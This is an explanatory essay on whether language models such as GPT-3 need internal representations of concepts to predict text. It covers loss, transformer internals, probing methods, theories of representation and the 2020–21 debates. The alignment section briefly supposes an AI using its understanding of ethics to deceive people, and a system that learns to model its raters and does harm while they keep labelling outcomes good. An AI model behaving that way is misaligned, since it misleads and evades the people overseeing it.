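# Do language models such as GPT-3 need explicit internal representations of human concepts to predict text?

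## What a language model computes and what counts as representing a concept

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. A language model takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. GPT-3 learned to do this only from the text of web pages, books and Wikipedia, without images or labels linking words to the things they refer to. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reported that it could also translate, answer trivia questions and do three-digit arithmetic.

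Some people think a system can't predict text as well as models like GPT-3 do without building internal representations of what the text is about, such as objects, places, people, cultures and values, while others think patterns among words are enough. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell cites a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Part of the difficulty is that "need" and "representation" are vague, and both are easier to define once it is clear what a language model computes.

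### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the unfinished sentence "The squirrel ran up the", it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A decent model might give "tree" 0.60, "wall" 0.10 and "stairs" 0.05 (these numbers are invented) and spread the remaining 0.25 over tens of thousands of other tokens.

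Training scores each prediction by its loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. The loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, if that token is "tree", and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, if it is "stairs". Gradient descent then calculates how a tiny change to each of the model's weights would alter the loss, and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Perplexity, a common measure of a model's predictions, is the exponential of the average loss. Brown and colleagues measured a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3 on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The previous best for a model with no special training on that collection was 35.8. GPT-3's average loss was therefore about the same as if it had given equal probability to twenty words, including the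 correct one, at each step.

The loss never reaches zero, because writers are not fully predictable. If p stands for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's, the average loss is

H(p) + D(p‖q),

where H(p) measures how unpredictable the text is in itself and D(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones. D is zero exactly when q equals p. A perfect predictor, then, is a model whose probabilities match the true ones in every context. It will still often be surprised.

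This formula has no term for trees. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein say a sceptic would naturally start from this point, since training on text rewards plausible continuations and does not directly push a model to represent the world or track the truth. Training can push a model to represent trees only indirectly, if doing so helps it predict text.

### Inside the transformer

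GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of neural network. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of 12,288 numbers. At this stage, the vector for "squirrel" contains no information about the words around it. The vectors then pass through 96 layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, so the vector at the last "the" can encode that a squirrel is running. A small feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

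Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each position as the residual stream. Every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back:

new vector = old vector + what attention adds + what the feed-forward network adds.

The residual stream carries results between layers but does no computation itself. It is a running total, so whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. If a model represents a tree while it processes a sentence, that representation would be in the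 activations.

A very simple model can complete the squirrel sentence. Elhage and colleagues studied very small transformers, starting with one that has no layers. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so at best it approximates a table of which word tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". After "the", it makes the same predictions whatever the subject of the sentence was. Adding a single layer of attention allows skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, raise the probability of C". One such rule could raise the probability of "tree" when "squirrel" came earlier and the current token is "the". A model built from these rules can finish the sentence correctly with no information about trees except how the word "tree" co-occurs with those two words. GPT-3 has 96 layers and can perform much more complex computations,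 but predicting "tree" correctly does not show that it used them.

### Three meanings of "need"

The claim that a language model needs to represent a concept can mean that any perfect predictor must represent it, that any predictor of limited size trained by gradient descent must, or that the models people have built do. People on both sides of the debate switch between these meanings, but the claim may be true in one sense and false in another.

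Perfect prediction does not require an explicit representation of trees. Imagine a table that lists every possible context and, beside each, the true probabilities of the next token. The table predicts perfectly, yet no part of it represents trees. Such a table could never exist, because GPT-3 takes in up to 2,048 tokens at once, and with a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, the number of full-length contexts has more than 9,000 digits. But the example is enough to show that explicit representations are not strictly necessary. A predictor must still, at a minimum, distinguish contexts that lead to different probabilities for the text that follows. Theorists have worked out this weaker requirement for transformers since 2024, under the name of belief states.

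Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, points out that most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text. A model that has not memorised Shakespeare's sonnets must predict a missing word in one of them some other way, and Søgaard argues that this requires semantics. GPT-3 could not have memorised most of its largest training source, a filtered crawl of the web, because training covered only about 44 percent of it.

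Even if a language model cannot memorise its training text, it might predict text using shortcuts rather than human concepts. Mitchell describes a network trained to classify photographs of skin lesions. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training photographs. The network used this shortcut without having memorised the photographs or having a concept of malignancy. Reasoning alone cannot settle whether a large text corpus contains enough shortcuts to make concepts unnecessary.

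For existing models, the question is an experimental one, though experiments bear on necessity only indirectly. Finding a tree representation in one trained model shows that training can produce one. If a model predicted just as well without a tree representation, that would show that training doesn't have to produce one.

### Present, readable, used

Suppose a model has just processed "The gardener pruned the plane". Here "plane" means a kind of tree, whereas in "The pilot landed the plane" it means an aircraft. Someone who says that the model represents the tree might mean any of several things.

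In the weakest sense, a model represents a concept if the information is present in its activations, meaning that some procedure, however complicated, could work out from them that the word "plane" in a given sentence refers to a tree. Almost any model meets this standard, so meeting it shows almost nothing. A human reader can tell from the text that the plane is a tree, and activations that merely preserve the text preserve that information too. No layer can contain more information about the tree than the text that produced it.

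A stronger claim is that a simple method can extract the fact from the model's activations. In that case the model has already distinguished planes that are pruned from planes that land, and has stored the result in an accessible form, for instance as a direction in the space of activations along which its state varies with "tree" or "not tree". A still stronger claim is that later layers use this state, so that the probabilities of "branches" and "runway" depend on it. An explicit representation, in the sense that matters for the GPT-3 dispute, has to be both readable and used, and it has to stand for trees in particular rather than gardening in general.

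### Probes and the trouble with strong ones

A probe is the standard tool for reading activations. To build one for "tree", a researcher collects a few thousand sentences and marks whether a chosen word in each refers to a tree. The researcher runs the language model over the sentences and saves the activations at that word from one layer. The language model does not change. The probe, a second and much smaller model, is then trained to predict the marks from the saved activations and tested on sentences not used to train it. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. If the sum is above zero, the probe classifies the word as referring to a tree.

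In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) asks what a probe's accuracy of, say, 87.8 percent should be compared with. A probe can also recover a good deal of information from the activations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

A strong probe, one with layers of its own, can also compute the answer itself. If the activations preserve which words were in the sentence, the probe can learn that "pruned" before "plane" means a tree. Its accuracy then reflects its own abilities and is little evidence of the language model's. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check called a control task. In the tree case, a researcher would toss a coin for every word in the vocabulary, so that "oak" might be labelled yes, "elm" no and "carburettor" yes, and keep those labels wherever the words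 occur. No language model has organised its activations around these coin tosses, so a probe that learns the labels must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

They tried this on ELMo, a 2018 language model, and the property they read was part of speech (45 categories, such as singular noun).

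| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes' scores on the real task alone do not distinguish them, but the scores on random labels show that the large probe could have got most of its real-task score by memorising. In a second task, the probes had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The probe with one large hidden layer scored 92.3 with the real labels and 93.0 with random ones.

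*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) objects that control tasks give each word a single label regardless of context, and so remove the ambiguity that makes the real task hard, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task falls substantially when a network with random weights replaces the trained one, so the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers an alternative that considers how complex a probe has to be as well as how accurate it is. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes.

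If a linear probe can identify trees but does badly on labels assigned by coin toss, that is decent evidence that the model itself distinguishes trees from other things. Failure to identify trees is weaker evidence that the model doesn't. The model may encode trees in a way that a weighted sum misses, or it may group plants into categories that nobody thought to label, since the researcher has to choose the category in advance.

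### Changing the activations

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a certain property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the models' activations.

Researchers therefore use causal interventions, in which they change the activations and observe the effect on the output. Suppose w is the tree direction, scaled to length one. Replacing h with h − (w·h)w removes the activation's component along that direction, and replacing it with h + αw, for some positive α, pushes it towards "tree". The remaining layers then run on the altered vector. If the model uses this direction to represent trees, adding αw at "plane" in the pilot's sentence should make "branches" more likely and "runway" less likely.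 Predictions unrelated to trees should stay roughly the same, since a change that disrupts every prediction shows only that the intervention damages the model.

Early experiments gave mixed evidence on whether language models use the properties that probes can detect in their activations. According to Belinkov's review, Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to subjects. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as parts of speech by projecting out one probe direction after another, and found that losing an easily detected property could do little harm to the model's predictions. A model does not necessarily use a property that a probe can detect, so each property needs its own test.

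### Correspondence and exploitation

Philosophers had been asking much the same question about brains. One popular family of theories, including the one in Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, holds that a set of internal states can represent a set of things by mirroring the relations among those things. The usual example is the rat hippocampus, where certain cells each fire when the rat is at a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together, so the pattern of joint firing mirrors the layout of the ground. A language model might have something similar for trees if its state for "oak" were closer to its state for "beech" than to its state for "cactus".

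Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies these theories to language models and warns that correspondence alone is not enough for representation. There are so many internal states, and so many ways to pair them with outside things, that some match will always exist. For example, distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but that would not mean the frog represents the asteroids.

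The missing condition is exploitation, which Williams, following Shea, divides into two requirements. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation, so that changing the distance between "oak" and "beech" changes what the model computes next. Causal interventions test this requirement. Second, the system must succeed at its task because the internal relation matches the outside one. The frog fails the second requirement even if its brain is sensitive to the distances in question, because asteroids have no bearing on catching flies.

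For a model trained only on text, the second part is hard to establish. Oaks resemble beeches, but the words "oak" and "beech" also appear in similar sentences, so a model could be exploiting its match with the sentences, and its match with the trees would be a by-product. Williams suggests looking at cases where the two matches differ. For instance, writers may well pair Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital. An experimenter could adjust a model's activations to fit either the geographical facts or writers' habits, and see which adjustment improves its performance more.

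A base model, which is trained only to predict text, performs well when it gives high probability to what people actually write, whether or not it is true. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most writers had not yet heard, "Warsaw" would remain the right prediction. A base model can still use facts to make its predictions. For example, starting from the correct capital and then changing it may help the model imitate someone who is bad at geography. But Williams considers the evidence that models do exploit real-world structure suggestive at best. Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident. They argue that language models meet each of five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation, including correspondence and causal effect.

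Models can represent a domain to different degrees. Mitchell describes a scale from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, who ranks models by the questions they can answer. In his solar system example, a look-up table holds fixed answers, a map shows which planet is nearest the sun, and an orrery (a clockwork model of the planets) shows where they will be tomorrow. A simulator can also work out what would happen if the sun were heavier. In the case of trees, the term "world model" might be used loosely both for a model that stores "acorn" beside "oak" and for one that can predict what happens to an oak when someone cuts its roots.

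### Why GPT-3 itself is hard to study

Outsiders have been able to use almost none of these methods on GPT-3, because OpenAI never released its weights. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) described the two open models it released that August as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. From June 2020, outsiders could send GPT-3 text over the internet and get text back. This allowed them to run behavioural tests, which look only at a model's outputs, but not to fit a probe to the residual stream or change an activation.

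Even the behavioural tests are flawed. Brown and colleagues tried to remove the questions in well-known benchmarks from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have been too expensive. Their own analysis suggested that the effect was small on most benchmarks. Nobody outside OpenAI can now rerun the tests. *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that OpenAI would withdraw the original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024 and replace them with davinci-002 and babbage-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page later gave 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both replacements, and by November OpenAI no longer listed them among the models awaiting shutdown.

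The internal evidence therefore comes from other models, either ones whose weights are public or small ones that researchers trained for the purpose. Applying it to GPT-3 relies on analogy. GPT-3 keeps GPT-2's architecture except for a change to some of the attention patterns, so the analogy is good in terms of design. It is weaker in terms of scale, because GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3.

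The leading models of 2026 are not clean evidence of what next-token prediction alone can teach. Developers train them on images as well as text, and then use reinforcement learning to reward outputs that score well. Williams notes that raters who reward true answers push a model towards the facts in a way that predicting text never did. If such a model can predict which way a leaning tree will fall, it may have learned this from photographs or rewards.

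## 2020–2021: the dispute over what GPT-3 had to learn

When GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, people outside OpenAI had only its training and its output as evidence of what it had learned. Some thought that enough text would force a model to learn about the world, while others thought that text alone could never teach a model what words mean. People who worried about controlling future AI systems asked more narrowly whether a model like GPT-3 would contain a usable concept of what humans value.

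### The argument from falling loss

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes what a language model would learn as its loss falls. It gives rough figures for the loss in bits per character, which is the same loss as before, but with base-2 logarithms and averaged over characters instead of tokens.

| What the model has learned | Loss (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
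| How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur | 5 |
| Which words exist, and how punctuation works | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to appear near each other | just under 3 |
| Some grammar, enough for "Jefferson was President after Washington" | 2 |
| Enough to sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| (A person guessing the next character) | 0.7 |

Simple statistics account for most of the fall in a model's loss. Branwen argues that the remaining loss comes from errors such as predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer, or calling someone alive and then, ten sentences later, dead. In his view, a model that has mastered spelling and grammar can lower its loss further only by learning such things as what freezers do and what death is. Leo Gao (2021) similarly concludes in *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* that, given rich enough data, a model must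 eventually represent abstract concepts to keep improving.

Each of these lessons reduces a model's average loss only slightly. In one of Branwen's examples, Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that can't connect the name with the pronoun gives "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds one bit to its loss at that point. The sentence has 73 characters, so the mistake adds about 0.014 bits per character there, and much less over a whole corpus, since most sentences contain no such choice.

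Knowledge of the world would lower the loss, but training won't necessarily produce it. Branwen himself had long felt that the argument was too much like a magic trick. Perhaps the world doesn't contain enough text for the faint signals of such knowledge to stand out from the noise, or the models are too small, or their architecture can't handle abstraction. A model might also use all its capacity on surface detail. Gao points out that the usual loss is lower for a grammatical paragraph full of factual errors than for an accurate one with bad grammar. A model might therefore memorise the name of every town on Earth, and learn to make typos the way people do, before it learned any logic.

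A model can also predict text well from surface detail alone. Branwen quotes a 2011 paper that compares two older results. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated, from people's guesses at the next letter, that English carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. In 1996 a program that used only the frequencies of character strings reached 1.46. On those figures, everything people know about language and the world might make their predictions better than the program's by as little as 0.2 bits per character.

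The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, divides the argument into four claims:

1. More computing power and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss could fall until only the true unpredictability of text is left.
3. A model that reached that point would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. Models will get smarter fast enough along the way for this to matter.

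Nostalgebraist accepts the first three and rejects the fourth, because most of the interesting abilities might appear only with the last small reduction in loss, which no feasible amount of computing could achieve. In the formula H(p) + D(p‖q), the argument is strong when D is almost zero, and nobody knew how close to zero D was for GPT-3.

Nostalgebraist argued that size added less than people thought, noting that GPT-3, given a few solved examples in its prompt, did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large. BERT-Large was an older Google model, 500 times smaller, that researchers had trained further on each task. The comparison is weak, as nostalgebraist knew. A base model also imitates writers' mistakes, so it can perform far worse when prompted than it is able to. Nostalgebraist published the draft four months after writing it and warned that some of its claims no longer held up.

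There were also positive reasons to expect training to teach a model more than surface detail. Branwen's example is addition. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would need, so memorising is easier early in training. But there are 810,000 ways to pair two three-digit numbers, and the web contains longer sums too, so predicting the text with a general method eventually takes less space than memorising. GPT-3's success at three-digit arithmetic fits this account.

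Gao makes a similar argument about concepts, comparing three ways a model could predict Wikipedia articles. It could learn only the correlations among words. It could represent geese, sunsets and the people who look at them, and work out what those people would write. Or it could simulate every particle on Earth, including Wikipedia's editors. All three could make identical predictions, and Gao thinks the first is obviously the easiest for Wikipedia alone. If the training data also include tweets, the model of word correlations has to relearn almost everything except grammar, while the model of people needs only small additions. As the data become more varied, modeling the people and things that produced them becomes easier relative to learning word correlations.

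This is a good reason to expect a large model to have something like a concept of a goose. But it is a guess about relative efficiency, and Gao called it largely personal intuition, with little experimental evidence on either side.

### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue that no amount of text is enough for a language model to learn meaning. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate, usually about the world outside language. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. A language model is trained only on e, so in their view it has nothing to learn the pairs from.

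They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way. Later a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus fails to give a useful answer. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, and one of its answers was to take a stick, punch the bear and run to the store.

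Bender and Koller also imagine a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but has never seen a program run. They say it could not be expected to execute one. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner might get some meaning from these tests if its designers had equipped it to recognise them, but they counted this as information beyond form. That concession is awkward for their argument because ordinary prose contains something similar whenever a writer reports what someone did and what happened next.

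*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), extends the argument to GPT-3 and similar models. It argues that a language model stitches together pieces of text according to how such pieces combined in its training data, "without any reference to meaning", and that the results seem meaningful because readers can't help imagining a speaker with something to say. According to the paper, the text is not grounded in communicative intent or in "any model of the world", since the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

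That reason supports the claim about intent much better than the claim about the world. A model that never shared a thought with anybody could still have an internal state that tracks whether the ice cream has frozen. The octopus could also have an internal state for coconuts, linked to its states for palms and ropes, and use it to predict B's messages, even if it couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile. Such a state would be readable and used. It might represent coconuts or only the word "coconut", which is the problem Williams raised about oaks and beeches.

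The sceptics also had experimental evidence. BERT scored surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Bender and Koller report that Niven and Kao (2019) then added negated versions of the test items, so that telltale words appeared equally often with each answer. BERT's score fell to chance, which showed that it had been relying on those words. This is strong evidence about BERT on that test and a reason to be wary of high scores in general, but it doesn't show that larger models, or even BERT on other text, have no concepts.

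### Meaning as relations

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that a word's meaning mostly doesn't come from the things it refers to. People understand "perpetual motion machine", though none can exist. "Postage stamp" does refer to real objects, but people can easily imagine stamps that are made of clear glass, are larger than a house, or are made from pheromones by intelligent ants. Something is a stamp, roughly, because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies in its relations to payment, letters and delivery.

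A model could plausibly learn such relations from text, because people who have the concepts wrote the text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. On this view, the octopus has an incomplete concept of a coconut, much as people had an incomplete concept of water before they knew it was H₂O.

They also conclude that what a model means by a word can be determined only from the relations among its internal states, not from its architecture, training data or objective. If they are right, the parrot argument fails, because its evidence that models lack a world model is their training data. The argument from falling loss has the same weakness, because its evidence that models have one is their objective. Their own case is also incomplete by this standard. They cite some studies of models' internal geometry, but much of their evidence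 is that models succeed at tasks that seem to need the right relations among concepts.

### Human values and the simulated forest

The dispute had practical consequences for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. A standard worry is the "paperclip maximiser", a powerful system that causes a disaster by pursuing some goal without a good model of human psychology and ethics. *Is GPT-3 the death of the paperclip maximizer* takes GPT-3 as a strong sign that such scenarios are not especially hard to avoid. If predicting text gives a model an understanding of ethics, perhaps developers can use it. Other alignment researchers replied that they had never expected ignorance to be the main problem, since a system could understand ethics perfectly well and use that understanding to deceive people. Still, a good concept of human values would be useful if someone could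 find it inside a model and direct a system towards it.

In a 2020 online discussion of GPT-3, the alignment researcher John Wentworth said that a GPT-style model should have no trouble learning a model of the world with human values embedded in it. But he doubted that prediction alone would make those values easy to find. The model might do its calculations with lower-level parts that amount to human values only in combination, and it might have no neuron that activates when people get what they value.

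His clearest example, in *Alignment By Default* (August 2020), is a simulation of a forest that tracks every molecule. It predicts everything the forest does, yet none of its variables stands for "tree". To find the trees, someone would need a further rule for deciding which molecules make up a tree at any moment. Similarly, a molecule-level simulation of people would predict everything they did because of their values, but anyone who wanted to point to those values would have to find them first. In both simulations, the information is present but not readable, in the sense used earlier.

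Wentworth's main opponent in the discussion thought this argument had a false implication. If systems trained for prediction have trouble with high-level concepts, they should also have trouble with dogs, since recognising a dog means building it up from legs, ears and fur. Wentworth replied that networks at the time used concepts because they lacked the computing power to simulate molecules. How high-level those concepts were depended on the available computing power, and nobody knew whether "human values" fell within the range that networks would use.

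The opponent then argued that a network trained on other animals has no concept of a koala, but has learned features from which a little more training could build one. Finding human values might be harder, but only by degree. Wentworth agreed that the two cases were alike, but denied that a system that labels koalas correctly must be using the concept of a koala. If the people who label the photographs sometimes mistake a wombat for a koala, a system that models the labellers will predict these mistakes, and so get a lower loss than one that models koalas. With enough computing power, training for prediction favours the model of the labellers. This hardly matters for koalas, but with values, the system would have learned what makes people call an outcome good. A powerful system that pursued this could do a lot of harm while people kept labelling the outcomes good.

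The opponent suggested that developers could get around this by collecting more labels wherever two candidate models disagree, or by keeping a range of different models that all fit the data. Wentworth replied that these are remedies for ambiguous data, whereas the data here completely determine the answer, which is a model of the labellers.

Another participant argued that even if a GPT-style model did represent human values somewhere, nothing would tie that representation to the phrase "human values". In this participant's view, people who write moral philosophy are confused and don't use the phrase consistently enough for a model to learn it as the name of one fixed concept. Prompting the model with the phrase would therefore produce the sort of thing people write around it. The opponent proposed asking what a committee of famous moral philosophers would endorse, but a model that predicts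 the committee's answers has learned about the committee, not necessarily about human values. Similarly, a probe trained on sentences that volunteers have marked as describing good outcomes may find the model's representation of what volunteers say rather than its representation of good outcomes.

The simulated forest shows that a system can predict very well without the concept of a tree, but it is much weaker evidence about GPT-3. Wentworth acknowledged that he was mainly thinking of far more powerful systems, and that he could give only an extreme upper bound on the computing power at which a predictor would stop using human concepts. Text also carries little information about molecules. As Gao points out, a great many states of the world lead to the same text, and even the most detailed data anyone could collect would not come close to determining the state of the particles.

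### Natural abstractions

*Alignment By Default* is more hopeful about real networks. Wentworth observes that networks with different designs and training data often have a single neuron, or a single direction, that responds to trees. A simulation of molecules shows that prediction doesn't guarantee this, so something else must explain it. His explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant far away from a thing and discards the rest. A person across a field can predict an oak's shade without knowing where its molecules are, because the noise in between wipes out their individual effects. If X is the complete state of the oak and Y is something far away, the summary f(X) should satisfy

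P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X)),

and the same f should work for many different choices of Y.

A molecular simulation doesn't need the summary f, because it carries all of X forward at every step. GPT-3's residual stream has no room for the state of every molecule in an oak, so the model has to pass on something much smaller. Wentworth therefore expects systems that predict well with limited computing to use natural abstractions internally. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide variety of systems, including people, will come to use the same abstractions. Later proofs about what a predictor must keep from the past make a related idea precise.

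Some evidence against the hypothesis came from image classifiers of the time, which relied heavily on texture, whereas people rely more on shape. Wentworth attributed this to training on still pictures and to an architecture that favours repeating patterns. He also accepted that abstractions depend on data. People who have never encountered snow, for example, probably have no concept of it, though they would soon form one if they moved somewhere snowy. A weaker version of the hypothesis, that similar data lead to similar concepts, is easier to defend. It also gives some reason to expect human concepts in GPT-3, whose data consist largely of what people chose to write about.

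In the post, Wentworth suggests that values are part of the information in the concept "human", as a branching pattern is part of the information in "tree". He gives about a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, will end up with a simple embedding of human values. He later complained that nearly everyone had misread him. He was confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but he was much less sure about values themselves, because cultures disagree far more about values than about what counts as a tree. The 70 percent is therefore better read as an estimate about the things people value. Since 2023, researchers have tested more directly whether models represent value concepts.

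A simple embedding of human values would not by itself make a system safe. *Alignment By Default* considers training the system further on human feedback. For this to work, the feedback would have to be good enough to point towards the embedded values, yet too noisy for the system to learn how the raters actually behave. Wentworth says there may be no feedback that meets both conditions. He puts the chance of success at 10 to 20 percent even if the embedding exists, and at about 10 percent overall.

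Gao gives another reason to care about models' internals even when two models produce the same text. A model of word correlations might do well on every question people thought to ask, then fail once the world changed enough, perhaps because of an AI system's actions. A model with roughly human concepts could also fail in unfamiliar conditions, but its failures would probably be easier to predict.

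### Predictions about ability

Some of the sceptics' predictions soon failed. Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", and got answers including seven, six and ten. They argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. By the time their paper appeared in July 2020, Brown and colleagues had reported that GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers.

Nostalgebraist expected larger language models to be useful but banal. They would not be smart in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and their apparent abstract reasoning would mostly be text that sounded like reasoning. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that Anthropic posted a five-page paper that month, signed by its model Claude, that settles a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces by building a counterexample.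 An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, which accept an argument only if every step follows, regardless of how much it sounds like reasoning.

This refutes the forecast about ability, although Claude, like other leading models, learned from more than text prediction. It does not show whether language models have an internal model of the world, because more than one kind of process could produce a correct proof or a correct Wikipedia article.

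## 2021 onwards: testing concepts of words and objects through a model's answers

Psychologists study people's concepts mostly by asking questions, such as which things are alike, what comes to mind on hearing a word, or whether an odd-looking object still counts as a mop. They infer the structure of the concepts from the answers. These methods suited GPT-3 because outsiders could only send it text and read its output.

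### Directions and colours

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether GPT-3 could learn to use words for directions and colours from a few examples, much as a person who learns which way is north also knows where south is. GPT-3 had never seen a direction or a colour, but if it had learned from text how the words for them relate to one another, these examples should be enough for it to work out the rest.

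The prompts contained small grids of zeros with a single 1 in each, and each grid was followed by a word for the position of the 1. A grid with the 1 in its top right corner, for instance, was followed by "northeast". The last grid had no word, and GPT-3 had to supply it. For colours, the prompts paired names with RGB codes, which set the amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen. Red, for example, is (255, 0, 0).

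In the easier version, the examples covered all the words and only the grid was new. GPT-3's first answer was right 45 percent of the time for six position words such as "left" and "top", and 43 percent for the eight compass points. In the harder version, the examples left some words out. A prompt might contain examples for "north", "east" and "northeast", followed by a grid whose answer was "southwest".

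GPT-3 could have answered some of these questions from memory, because the web has many tables that pair colour codes with names. Patel and Pavlick therefore repeated the tests in rotated worlds. They turned the whole colour space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so that "red" went with a different code but pink was still as close to red as before. They turned the compass points in the same way and swapped position words such as "left" and "right". In a scrambled world, they assigned the names at random, which also destroyed the relations between them. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on the words that the examples left out.

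| Words | True world (%) | Rotated worlds (%) | Scrambled world (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions (6 words) | 28 | 27 | 13 |
| Compass points (8 words) | 30 | 29 | 8 |
| Colours (367 names) | 23 | 21 | 11 |

Rotation made almost no difference, but scrambling cut every score by more than half, so GPT-3 was not just recalling tables. None of the four GPT-2 sizes that Patel and Pavlick tested got more than 14 percent of the missing direction words right. *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes the colour result as a sign that GPT-3 had learned the structure of colour space and could use it to locate new colours.

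The scoring for colours was generous. An answer counted as right if it matched part of the correct name, such as "red" for "deep tuscan red". Every prompt also included the primary colours, so GPT-3 could get some credit by naming the nearest one. Patel and Pavlick report that requiring exact names lowers the scores but leaves the pattern the same. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers were close to the right colour, such as "wine" for "dark red". On average, its answers were 96 units from the right colour in RGB space, compared with 175 for a colour name picked at random.

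This is good evidence that the relations among colour words in GPT-3 match some of the relations among colours. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, had already looked for such a match inside BERT and two similar models. They compared the models' vectors for colour words with a standard map in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people, and found similar relations in both. But RGB codes are themselves text, and Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that learning from text roughly which numbers are close together may have been enough for their task.

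### Mops, pencils and whistles

Concepts also involve causes. According to a psychological theory called HIPE, people judge whether something is a mop from its history (what someone made it for), the user's intention, its physical structure, and the events in which someone uses it. History and intention affect the judgment mostly through physical structure and events. People who know that an object is a bundle of thick cloth on a long stick judge it much the same whether Jane made it to wipe the floor or the cloth got stuck to the stick while she was clearing the attic. Their judgment changes a lot if the bundle consists of plastic bags.

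Chaigneau and colleagues confirmed this pattern in people in 2004, using short stories about a mop, a pencil and a whistle. Each story changed one of the four factors. People then judged whether the name fit the object, whether the story illustrated the object's function, and whether the object would do the job. In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023), Musker and Pavlick gave the same stories to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

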